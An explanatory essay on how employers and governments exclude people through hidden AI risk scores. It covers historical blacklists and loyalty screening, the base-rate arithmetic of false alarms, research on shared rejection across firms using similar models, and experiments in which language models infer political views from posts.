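# Quiet exclusion by AI risk scores in hiring, vetting and access decisions

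## How a person comes to be scored and turned away without knowing

Quiet exclusion means refusing someone a job, security clearance, visa, loan or other access because of a score or profile that they do not know about and cannot contest. The refusal is usually based on a risk score, a number or label that estimates how likely someone is to do something unwanted, or how well they fit. Employers and governments kept files for this purpose long before they had software for it. Those files had many of the same problems, and software has mainly made it easier to judge each additional person.

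### From application to refusal

A woman with ten years' experience in warehouses might apply online for a supervisor's job by uploading a CV and answering a chatbot's questions. Without her knowledge, the employer's software may also collect behavioral traces, which are records of ordinary activity such as posts, likes, purchases, locations and typing patterns. *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, describes a feature called "candidate enrichment", sold by the recruitment platform Manatal, that scrapes public social media to build profiles of applicants. (Governments run similar checks on the accounts of visa applicants.) The software matches accounts to her using details such as a name, an email address, a town or a past employer. If another woman shares her name and town, the wrong posts can end up in her file.

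Next the software turns this material into features, which are quantities it can compute with, such as years in the last job, number of employers since 2020, and share of online posts that sound angry. Many features are proxies, meaning they stand in for something that isn't measured, as a favorite band can stand in for a political party. To estimate whether an applicant will stay, for example, the software can count how often she has left jobs. A formula or a model then combines the features into a score. Eightfold, whose hiring software Microsoft and PayPal use, rates fit from zero to five. Kulp reported in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (2026) that job seekers are suing over the data behind that score and that the company denies their account.

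An employer can set a minimum score for applicants. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, told applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that a system may reject anyone who scores below the minimum before a recruiter sees the application. An employer can also rank applicants, in which case the outcome depends on who else applied. If 400 people apply and the manager reads only the top 20 applications, the person ranked 21st is passed over even though nobody found anything wrong with her.

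A person is usually involved in the final decision. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review every score. In practice, the manager reviews the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. To the manager, this probably feels like choosing among good candidates. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although the manager nominally made them.

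### What the score is about

A score may concern a past fact, a future act or a disposition, and some of these are much easier to check than others. A conviction is a past fact, so if a database attributes one to the wrong person, the court record will settle the matter. A loan default, a theft or a leak is a future act, which no document can confirm in advance. A lender can wait and count how many of the borrowers it scored as risky failed to pay, but this check is partial because the lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

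A disposition is a lasting tendency, such as honesty, loyalty or agreeableness, that somebody infers from what a person does. Calling someone "hostile" or a "team player" describes a disposition. Recruitment tools already make such inferences. *Making automated decisions during recruitment*, by the law firm Pannone Corporate, lists predicting personality type among the uses that the ICO found early in the hiring process.

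No event ever proves whether someone is a team player. An employer can compare the score with a supervisor's later rating, but that rating is also an opinion. The label is even harder for the person to dispute. While a borrower can produce bank statements, someone labeled disloyal can only deny it, as a disloyal person would too. Years of good conduct are only limited evidence against the label, because it concerns what the person would do in a situation that has not come up yet. The public seems to recognize the difference, as people surveyed for the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs but particularly wary of profiling, such as online behavioral assessments.

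### What keeps it quiet

Exclusion is quiet when nobody tells the person that a score exists or why they were refused, they cannot see the data or appeal, and the refusal looks like ordinary bad luck. The lack of notice causes most of the harm. Under UK rules, an applicant whom a system rejects without real human involvement may ask how it reached the decision, contest it and demand that a person review it. But an applicant who thinks a recruiter read her CV and preferred someone else won't know to use those rights.

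Exclusion by a risk score can look like bad luck. Most job applications fail anyway, so one more refusal is not evidence of exclusion, and even fifty in a row may only mean that the job market is poor or the CV is weak.

This can happen without an employer deliberately hiding anything. The ICO spoke to more than thirty employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely making solely automated decisions. Many had not considered that they were doing so. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, their privacy notices often gave only general information about the tools or pointed to a third party's policy, and did not explain the logic or the likely consequences. These employers had volunteered to talk to a regulator, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

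### What language models changed

Until recently, sorting people's writing by political stance or attitude required labeling many examples by hand and training a classifier on them to answer that one question. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) recounts how such custom models dominated text annotation in social science before researchers moved to prompting general-purpose language models. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes the promise of cheap and correct labeling from "a few well-crafted prompts". Social scientists now use the method to code stance and ideology in datasets far larger than a human team could annotate. An employer can use the same model to classify an applicant's posts in the same way, and can change the question by rewriting the prompt. According to Privacy International, the hiring platform Talenteria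 says on its website that it uses ChatGPT for initial candidate screening.

With the old method, somebody had to write down what "hostile" meant in order to label examples, and the labeled examples could then be used to count the program's mistakes. Both steps are optional with a prompt, so although careful researchers still take them, a recruiter in a hurry can skip them.

Even researchers have not settled how far to trust any single label. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) describes how a chat model answers in free text, which a second step must then convert into a label. When that step fails, it produces a wrong label without an error message. The paper tested another type of model, which returns a choice with a confidence score. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.063 on a task about Indian English dialect,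 while the median on related tasks was 0.157. A stated confidence of 90 percent can therefore be reliable on one question and much less reliable on another, and an employer cannot know which applies without measuring the gap for its own question.

A language model can give a reason along with its score, such as that the candidate's posts "suggest difficulty with authority", whereas older classifiers returned only a number. The reason reads like a finding, but the model generates it as it generates any other text, and it may not be what determined the score. A fluent reason still makes the score harder to doubt for anyone reading the file.

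### The same practice on paper

Loyalty screening means checking whether a person is faithful to a state, employer or party before giving or keeping access. The United States government did this on a very large scale after March 1947, when President Truman ordered a loyalty investigation of everyone entering civilian federal employment. *Executive Order 9835*, published by the Truman Library, describes a process similar to the warehouse applicant's pipeline. Investigators gathered traces from FBI and military intelligence files, the House Committee on Un-American Activities, local police, schools and former employers. A central master index tied the files to names. "Sympathetic association" with an organization on the Attorney General's list could serve as a proxy for disloyalty. The threshold was "reasonable grounds" for believing the person disloyal.

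Accused employees had the right to written notice, a hearing with a lawyer, and an appeal. But the charges only had to be as specific as security allowed, and investigators could withhold informants' names.

The case of Dorothy Bailey, a training officer in a federal agency, shows how much that exception took away. In July 1948 she received a letter saying there was information that she was or had been a member of the Communist Party. She denied it under oath and admitted only a short past membership in another organization on the list. No witness testified against her at either of her two hearings, and she collected affidavits from about seventy people for the second. As the dissenting judge recounted in the D.C. Circuit's *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950), she asked whether her accusers had been active in her union, which had factional quarrels. The review board's chairman replied that he hadn't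 "the slightest knowledge as to who they were". He had unsworn statements and the FBI's assurance that the informants were reliable. The board found against her. The appeals court struck down a three-year bar on federal employment but upheld her removal, and in 1951 an evenly divided Supreme Court let that stand, as Beringer noted in *Constitutional Law-Executive Powers-Right to Remove Executive Employees*.

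Bailey had notice, a hearing and an appeal, but she could not answer the evidence because she could not see it. She could only offer evidence of her character, such as her support for the Marshall Plan. Her judges were hardly better able to test the file. The Truman Library's *Truman’s Loyalty Program* cites estimates of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations among more than five million federal workers screened from 1947 to 1956. These totals don't show how many of those who resigned had anything to hide.

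Workers blacklisted by Britain's Consulting Association were given no hearing. The fullest account is *Blacklisting in Employment*, a 2013 interim report by the House of Commons Scottish Affairs Committee. Construction companies had pooled information on "disruptive" workers since a national strike in the early 1970s. In 1993 they moved the files to the Association, a new body with Ian Kerr as its chief officer. Members paid an annual fee, initially £3,500, plus between £1.00 and £2.20 for each name they checked. A company faxed over a list of people it was thinking of hiring, and Kerr looked them up and telephoned back "all clear", or all clear except for a certain name. He told the personnel clerk nothing more and read the worker's card only to a senior contact at the company. Members destroyed the lists of names at the end of each working day.

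The committee's chairman published extracts from the cards. Because he selected them, they show what kinds of entry the system allowed but not how common each kind was. Many are bare judgments of character or warnings, such as "troublemaker", "bad all round" and "do not touch!!" Others describe lawful acts as character traits, such as a worker who "showed signs of militancy over safety". Some record guesses about identity, such as that a man "could perhaps be a son of" somebody else on file. One card concerns a worker who asked through a friend, a project manager, why a firm had not taken him on in 2005. The friend told him that he had not passed the company's security processing, and also said that the worker had been there for six years through subcontractors and was one of the best workers. The card records this praise, and that the company would "note and monitor".

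A mistake in an open reference may be corrected, because its subject can object. Here the only people who could have spotted the errors were the ones the system kept out. Kerr maintained that a card did not automatically bar anyone and that the companies made their own decisions, a defense the Scottish Affairs Committee rejected as "verbal gymnastics". Vendors make a similar argument when they describe a score as mere decision support, and it should likewise be checked against what recipients do with the score.

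The list came to light after The Guardian published an article in 2008. The ICO traced the Association to Droitwich, a town in the English Midlands, obtained a warrant and searched the office in February 2009. It found details of 3,213 workers, according to the UK Parliament's *MPs call for evidence on blacklisting in employment* (2012), and more than 40 firms had used them. A court fined Kerr £5,000, which the construction company Sir Robert McAlpine paid. The ICO then invited workers who suspected they were listed to get in touch. About 2,400 people telephoned, and the ICO positively identified 198 of them in the files. Many records were incomplete or out of date, so the ICO did not write to the rest of the people on the list. As a result, most of them did not learn from the ICO that they were listed. The UK has since legislated to extend its blacklisting protections to lists that predictive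 technology creates, and the change is expected to take effect in 2027, according to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*.

### Why institutions screen

The institutions had some good reasons. An employer who hands over keys, cash or customer records can be harmed by trusting the wrong person, and so can its customers and other staff. Lenders face fraud, and governments face espionage. The majority in Bailey's case thought infiltration by sympathizers of a hostile government was a real danger. It argued well for secrecy, saying that if the President had to name informants and reveal methods, he could remove one suspect only by making the next harder to find. Fraud departments reason the same way when they decline to explain their rules. The construction firms' worries were real too, since a dispute on site could mean delays and contract penalties. Their case also shows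 how easily a real interest in avoiding losses can lead firms to keep a list of people who complained about safety.

Employers can also receive too many applications for anyone to read them all with care. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4 million applications to 156 employers, an average of more than 25,000 each.

Human recruiters also have flaws: they get tired, favor people who resemble them and judge the same CV differently on different days. The Consulting Association's cards relied entirely on human judgment. A fixed rule at least applies the same test to everyone, and an auditor can rerun it. This may be the best argument for automated screening, but it holds only if the system gives the same application the same score each time. Privacy International tested this in early 2026 by setting up ten identical job listings and sending each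 an application with the same CV, first for a technologist's post and then for a legal officer's. On both platforms it tested, Manatal and Talenteria, identical CVs received different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to separate an interview from a rejection, and a real applicant, who would have applied only once, would not have seen them.

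## The arithmetic of screening: false alarms and shared rejections

A system that always gave the same CV the same score could still be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged. This happens when the trait it screens for is rare, even if the test is fairly good.

### Why most flagged people can be innocent

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the trait who are flagged. A false positive is a flagged person without the trait, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the trait who are flagged. The base rate is the share of the screened population that has the trait. Together, sensitivity, the false positive rate and the base rate determine the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the trait. A manager reviewing a flagged person's file needs to know this value. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, because "the test catches 80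 percent of disloyal people" sounds like "80 percent of the people it catches are disloyal".

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects these quantities. In words, count the flagged people who have the trait and divide by the number of all flagged people. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a government agency screens 100,000 employees, of whom 100 are disloyal. Its test catches 80 percent of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal ones. It therefore flags 80 disloyal people and 4,995 loyal ones, so only 1.6 percent of the people it flags are disloyal. If the agency dismisses everyone the test flags, it dismisses about 62 loyal employees for each disloyal one.

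The maker of this test could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy, but a test that passed everybody would be 99.9 percent accurate. The test is 16 times as likely to flag a disloyal employee as a loyal one, so a flag multiplies the odds of disloyalty by 16. Because those odds start at 1 to 999, a flag raises them to only 16 to 999, or about 1 to 62.

Most tests produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the test flags a person. A higher threshold flags fewer loyal people but misses more disloyal ones. The table shows the original example, a stricter threshold with made-up error rates, and two populations in which the trait is more common. Each row covers 100,000 people.

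| Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flagged, with trait | Flagged, without trait | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 0.5% | 40 | 500 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% |
| 3 in 10 | 80% | 5% | 24,000 | 3,500 | 87% |

The stricter threshold misses 60 of the 100 disloyal employees, and more than nine in ten of the people it flags are still loyal. To make even half of the flags correct while catching 80 percent of disloyal employees, the agency would need a false positive rate of about 0.08 percent. The last row shows how the result changes for a common outcome. If three in ten new hires leave within a year, a test this good at spotting them would usually be right. The arithmetic is therefore a strong objection to screening for spies or saboteurs, but a much weaker one to screening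 for common outcomes. Nobody knows the base rate of a disposition such as disloyalty, so it is also impossible to calculate how often a flag for it is right.

### The polygraph study

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, has screened employees with the polygraph. A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for such screening and worked through a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

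If the threshold is set to catch about 80 percent of spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail the test, so about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If it is set to protect loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The second threshold still classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, which shows that overall accuracy can mean little when the trait is rare.

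The real polygraph is probably less accurate than the table assumes. The table uses an accuracy index of 0.90, which means the test has a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person. An index of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the laboratory data that the National Research Council assembled, the median was 0.86. Most of those experiments used mock crimes, so the examiner could ask about one specific act. A screening examiner has to ask broader questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer.

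The Council concluded that the department faced "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many threats. It also worried about the spies who pass, because officials who trust the test may relax other precautions. The department later cut the number of employees covered by the program from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The cut reduces false alarms roughly in proportion, but it makes each flag more trustworthy only if spies are more common in the posts still covered than in those dropped.

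### When a weak test makes a good first filter

Defenders of screening can reply that a flag need only prompt an investigation. If the agency in the first example investigates only the 5,075 people its test flags, it does about a twentieth of the work of investigating everyone and still reaches 80 of the 100 disloyal employees. Doctors use imperfect tests this way, but the National Research Council pointed out that they only occasionally do so for very rare conditions, and then only when the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or a more accurate follow-up test exists. The Council knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph. It advised that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against the employee.

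The follow-up helps most when its mistakes are independent of the test's mistakes. Suppose investigators correctly confirm 90 percent of the disloyal people the test flagged and wrongly confirm 1 percent of the loyal ones. They confirm 72 disloyal people and about 50 loyal ones, so 59 percent of their findings are right. If they instead know the score, and for half of the loyal people find something in the file that seems to justify it, they confirm about 2,500 loyal people, and less than 3 percent of their findings are right.

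The second look also has to do little harm to the person under suspicion. Inquiries that suspend people's access for a year, or that colleagues hear about, punish thousands of loyal people before anyone clears them. The second look also has to let the person answer the evidence, which Dorothy Bailey's hearings did not allow.

An employer with hundreds of applicants for one post has little reason to pay for any of this. In the worked example, the people who pass include 20 disloyal ones among 94,925, or about 1 in 4,700, compared with 1 in 1,000 before screening. To get this safer group, the screener turns away 5 percent of the good candidates. That harms the people rejected, but the screener loses almost nothing as long as good candidates are plentiful. A filter can therefore be well worth buying even if nearly everyone it rejects is innocent, so the buyer's satisfaction is no evidence that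 the rejections were correct.

Screening can also work by deterrence. The Council thought polygraph programs might discourage wrongdoing and prompt confessions because people believe the test works. A risk score can't have either effect on people who don't know it exists.

### Being turned down everywhere

A false alarm from one employer is a nuisance. Shared rejection, where a person is refused everywhere because many decision makers rely on the same or similar scores, is much more harmful.

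Suppose that each of ten employers wrongly rejects a qualified applicant with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, all ten reject her with probability 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use one score and one threshold, they are in effect making a single decision, and all ten reject her 30 percent of the time. If they buy scores from three vendors whose errors are independent, the figure is 2.7 percent. In all three cases, an average of three of the ten employers reject her. An auditor who checks the employers one at a time will find the same 30 percent error rate at each and can't tell these cases apart.

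The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman warned in 2022 of "algorithmic leviathans". They argue that a single employer with an odd criterion does not necessarily wrong the people it turns away, because they can try somewhere else. If a whole industry applies the same criterion, they have nowhere else to try, and exclusion on that scale needs a justification that an accidental pattern in the training data doesn't provide. Creel and Hellman would rather break up the uniformity, for instance by choosing at random among equally good models, than try to find and correct every mistake. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) responds to their warning.

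Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The paper proves that, however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that makes the firms' combined hires worse if both use it than if both rely on their own evaluators. Yet each firm does better by using that algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

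The loss arises because the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's runner-up when both firms use the algorithm. Its own evaluators would give it a fresh opinion. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the true values of the candidates whom π puts first and second. One condition of the theorem is that E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0, meaning that even when the rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice of either is still better on average than its second choice. The other condition is that a firm does better when the firm ahead of it ranks less accurately and so leaves better people behind. The loss disappears as the algorithm approaches perfection, since both firms then hire the two best candidates. The loss may also be modest in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds it in a related hiring market and concludes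 that monoculture, the use of one algorithm or very similar ones by many decision makers, doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

### How much do shared scores overlap?

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision maker. In tests on standard fairness datasets, training models on the same data reliably increased this homogenization, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results.

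The best evidence from real hiring comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who studied 4 million applications, all made through one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks, and a model for each position recommends them or doesn't. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation for any of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8 percent, so if the ten decisions were independent, only about 0.02 percent of these applicants would be rejected for all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions are stricter than others. One reason for the overlap is that 42 of the models screened applicants at more than one company. Another is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor result can count against someone for most of a year.

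Bommasani and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, and found that the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. Those applicants were fictitious, however, and probably varied less in quality than real ones, so some of the contrast may come from the applicants rather than the software. In a simulation where every applicant applied to every position, at least one model recommended each of them. But because rejections overlapped, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

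Using language models from different developers may not stop employers from rejecting the same applicants, because the models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms' choices had been independent.

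*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates for a job. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked her less than half the time, which would happen to about 1 percent of candidates if each model's preference were a coin toss. The exclusion rate was 5.6 percent before post-training and 17.3 percent after. Much of the increase seems to reflect better judgment, because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience, and accurate models should agree about a weak candidate. In an experiment that varied the graduation date on otherwise identical profiles, the rate was 20.1 percent for older candidates and 14.5 percent for younger ones, a difference that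 is harder to justify. The ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the results may differ for the largest models, although Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect less overlap.

All these measurements depend on what the analyst counts as independence. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that measured monoculture can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. Ten models that all reject an applicant for lacking a required license are not sharing a mistake if ten careful recruiters would do the same. To measure shared error, a researcher needs to know which applicants would have done well in the job. Kim and colleagues came closest by rating 450 pairs of CVs and jobs by hand and comparing the models' ratings with their own, but hand ratings don't show how anyone performed in a job.

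### Does anyone lose a job overall?

Hedden and Raghavan (the latter helped prove the 2021 theorem) think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even when firms share an algorithm, a candidate rejected by one may be hired by the next, because the first firm's favorite is no longer available and the runner-up moves to the top. Independent algorithms can also exclude a candidate whom they all rank second. On their view, the calculation with ten employers looks alarming because it assumes that a firm hires anyone above a fixed threshold, and therefore that there are more jobs when the algorithms differ.

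Kim and colleagues found some support for this when their simulated firms had one job each to fill. The applicants who got jobs were happier with them when every firm used the same model, because the applicants firms preferred could choose among several offers. Sending more applications also helped less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when firms' preferences were random, but only about twice as likely when all firms shared a model. This helps people who can't apply widely, but it makes it harder to make up for a wrong score by sending more applications.

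The reply works for a fixed number of jobs, but it is much weaker for loans and security clearances, where the decision usually depends on a threshold and approving one person rarely takes a place from another. The calculation with ten employers applies to those cases almost unchanged. Even in hiring, the headcount describes a single round. A person near the bottom of a shared ranking will be near the bottom again next month, whereas with independent rankings, the people rejected everywhere tend to change from round to round. Hedden and Raghavan accept that using a variety of algorithms helps gather information, since it combines several opinions and gives unfamiliar kinds of candidates more of a chance. They argue that one algorithm built by combining many could do as well, though they are unsure that firms could build it in practice.

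Using more varied models need not reduce accuracy, because models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. But according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training often fails to produce such variety unless developers deliberately aim for it. How much models disagree also depends on the case. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studied a tool for predicting reoffending and found that similarly accurate models agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case. Where they disagreed, giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produced effectively made the results less arbitrary. An employer could likewise reject only the people whom all the similarly accurate models reject.

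### Mistakes that nobody sees

An employer, like a lender, finds out when it has trusted the wrong person, but not when it has rejected someone who would have been honest. The agency in the first example may eventually catch some of the 20 disloyal employees who passed its test, but if it dismissed the 4,995 loyal people it flagged, it will never learn that they were loyal. Its experience will therefore only give it reasons to flag more people.

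The data that developers use to build these systems have the same gap. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) finds it at the lender Upstart and at the hiring company HireVue, which trains its models on people the client has already hired. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics trained each model with at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from the company's database as negative examples. Such a model learns what distinguishes current staff from other people. The data don't show which rejected applicants would have been good at the job, so an accuracy figure calculated from them can't show how many there were.

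Past treatment can distort the data further. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to return to the hospital, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* gives the example of a seemingly accurate prediction that someone is at high risk of unemployment. If employers avoid her because of it, the long gap in her work history will seem to confirm the prediction.

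The obvious way to count false alarms is to accept a small random sample of the people with bad scores and see how they do. A lender can do this with small loans. An employer could interview a few applicants with bad scores each month without telling the interviewer which ones they are. This would cost little, but it would produce an interviewer's opinion instead of the missing outcome. In loyalty screening, nobody will give suspected spies access to secrets to check the error rate. False alarms are therefore hardest to count there, where the low base rate already makes them most likely.

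### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, identified 47 such systems and chose eight with serious consequences, including tools for bail, lending, hiring and child protection. They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a particular one is not. In the 2024 journal version, they write that the approach fails "on its own terms", meaning it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers promise.

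They raise seven objections. First, even a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it doesn't show what the decision will change. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) builds on this point to argue for evaluating such systems by their effects. Second, the measured target can differ from the real goal, as when sales figures stand in for job performance. Third, training data often differ from the people the system later scores. One bail tool was used in places where violent reoffending was more than ten times rarer than in its training data, which led to too much detention, as Bayes' rule would predict. Fourth, social outcomes are hard to predict. Fifth, error rates differ between groups in ways that no adjustment to the algorithm fully removes. Sixth, a proper appeals process uses up the savings from automation. Seventh, people learn to game the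 measure, for example by filling a CV with words from the job advertisement.

Wang and colleagues cite accuracy values of 0.68 to 0.81 for HireVue's models. The polygraph's laboratory median was 0.86 on the same scale, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ so much. A tool in that range can sort a large pile of applications somewhat better than chance, but it can't support a confident statement about one applicant.

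The evidence for the argument is uneven. Wang and colleagues checked each of the seven objections against each of the eight systems and found at least some evidence in all 56 combinations. In 34 of them the evidence was partial or circumstantial, including all seven for the life insurance tool. They attribute this to companies' secrecy and a lack of research, which is plausible, but secrecy isn't evidence that a system fails. They also chose the eight systems for their importance, so the results don't show how a typical system performs. These limits do little to weaken the proposal about the burden of proof, since the developer holds the missing information.

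A more serious reply is that human judgment has many of the same faults. A manager also never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, relies on proxies and falls for rehearsed answers. Wang and colleagues accept that human decisions have serious flaws. They cite COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that was only about as accurate as people with little or no experience of criminal justice. That also supports the reply, because using those people instead would not have improved accuracy. Showing that a score is mediocre doesn't settle whether to use it if the alternative is a tired recruiter's hunch.

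The reply does not remove the difference in scale between a prejudiced manager, who can shut someone out of one firm, and a widely sold model, which can shut someone out across an industry. Wang and colleagues demand less justification for hiring tools than for bail decisions partly because a jobseeker can usually try other companies with other criteria. Shared scores weaken that assumption, so hiring tools deserve more suspicion than Wang and colleagues give them.

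Wang and colleagues' definition also leaves out some of the newest practices. A recruiter who asks a language model whether an applicant's posts seem "hostile" isn't predicting any particular event. Wang and colleagues would probably class this as automating judgment, which they think has every weakness of human judgment except inconsistency. Even that exception is doubtful, because platforms already on sale have given identical CVs different scores.

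Institutions could instead use simple formulas that a person can work out by hand. On a range of tasks, these do about as well as machine learning, and an applicant can check them. Where too many people qualify, an institution could draw lots among those who meet a minimum standard. A lottery still turns good people away, but it doesn't label them, and losing one draw doesn't make anyone more likely to lose the next.

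## Experiments on inferring political views and personality

The worked examples so far used assumed error rates. For political party and personality, researchers have measured actual error rates by comparing a program's guesses with other evidence, usually what people say about themselves. A trace can correlate with a trait across a group, as when a singer's fans lean toward one party, but that doesn't show that a program can classify an individual correctly, let alone reliably enough to justify refusing that person a job.

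Early studies trained special models on data from many people whose traits the researchers already knew. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted private traits from Facebook likes, and in 2021 Kosinski inferred political orientation from photographs of faces. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could infer attributes such as location and occupation from Reddit posts without this special training.

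*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which someone complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and a crowded mall before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer, and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The writer states neither a city nor an age, but the Industrial Area is a district of Doha, and a person who was at school in 2010 is probably about 28 to 33 now.

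### Guessing a party from ordinary posts

To infer political views, researchers now largely use language models instead of likes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested the models on text from two websites. On Debate.org, where users argue for or against a proposition, 3,511 users had stated a party, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers sampled 1,000 people from each of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, choosing only people whose comments there had received more upvotes than downvotes. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person, excluding those from the two partisan forums, and combined each person's comments in any one forum into a single text, which left 1,992 Reddit users. To check the labels, five of the researchers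 guessed the party behind 50 comments from the partisan forums, and their guesses matched the labels 85 percent of the time on average.

The researchers gave the texts to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. For each text, each model had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

The results are F1 scores, which combine positive predictive value and sensitivity. Researchers in this field call them precision, *P*, and recall, *R*:

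F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. In a sample split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, a program that labels everyone Republican finds every Republican, but half its labels are wrong, so its F1 for Republicans is 0.67. Its F1 for Democrats is 0 because it finds none. Its macro F1, the average over the two parties, is 0.33, while random guessing scores 0.5. If the errors in such a sample fall evenly on both parties, macro F1 equals accuracy, so 0.80 means the model is right about four people in five.

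| GPT-4o's macro F1 | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| All of a user's non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| The same, after stricter removal of political content | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| All of a user's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

From a single text, GPT-4o was right a little less than two times in three. Llama scored 0.619 on Debate.org and only 0.534 on Reddit. Much of the improvement from combining a user's texts came from the confidence ratings. GPT-4o's guesses were about as good as chance when its confidence was lowest, but F1 was above 0.8 when its confidence was highest. The method that usually worked best took a majority vote among only the texts that shared the user's highest confidence rating. On Reddit this used about 2.4 of a typical user's 21 non-political texts and raised F1 from 0.606 for single texts to 0.799. A single comment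 on a topic like electric cars can therefore make a user easy to classify, even if their other comments reveal little about their politics.

Some topics revealed much more about political views than others. On Debate.org, arguments about religion (0.742) were nearly as revealing as arguments about politics, followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Sports, music, fashion and movies revealed least. Topics tended to be more revealing if their language resembled political debate or if many of the same users also debated politics. GPT-4o was more confident about texts containing words such as "abortion", "climate", "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Republicans and Democrats used some of these words, including "abortion", about equally often, so the model must have drawn on what people wrote about the subject as well as the word itself.

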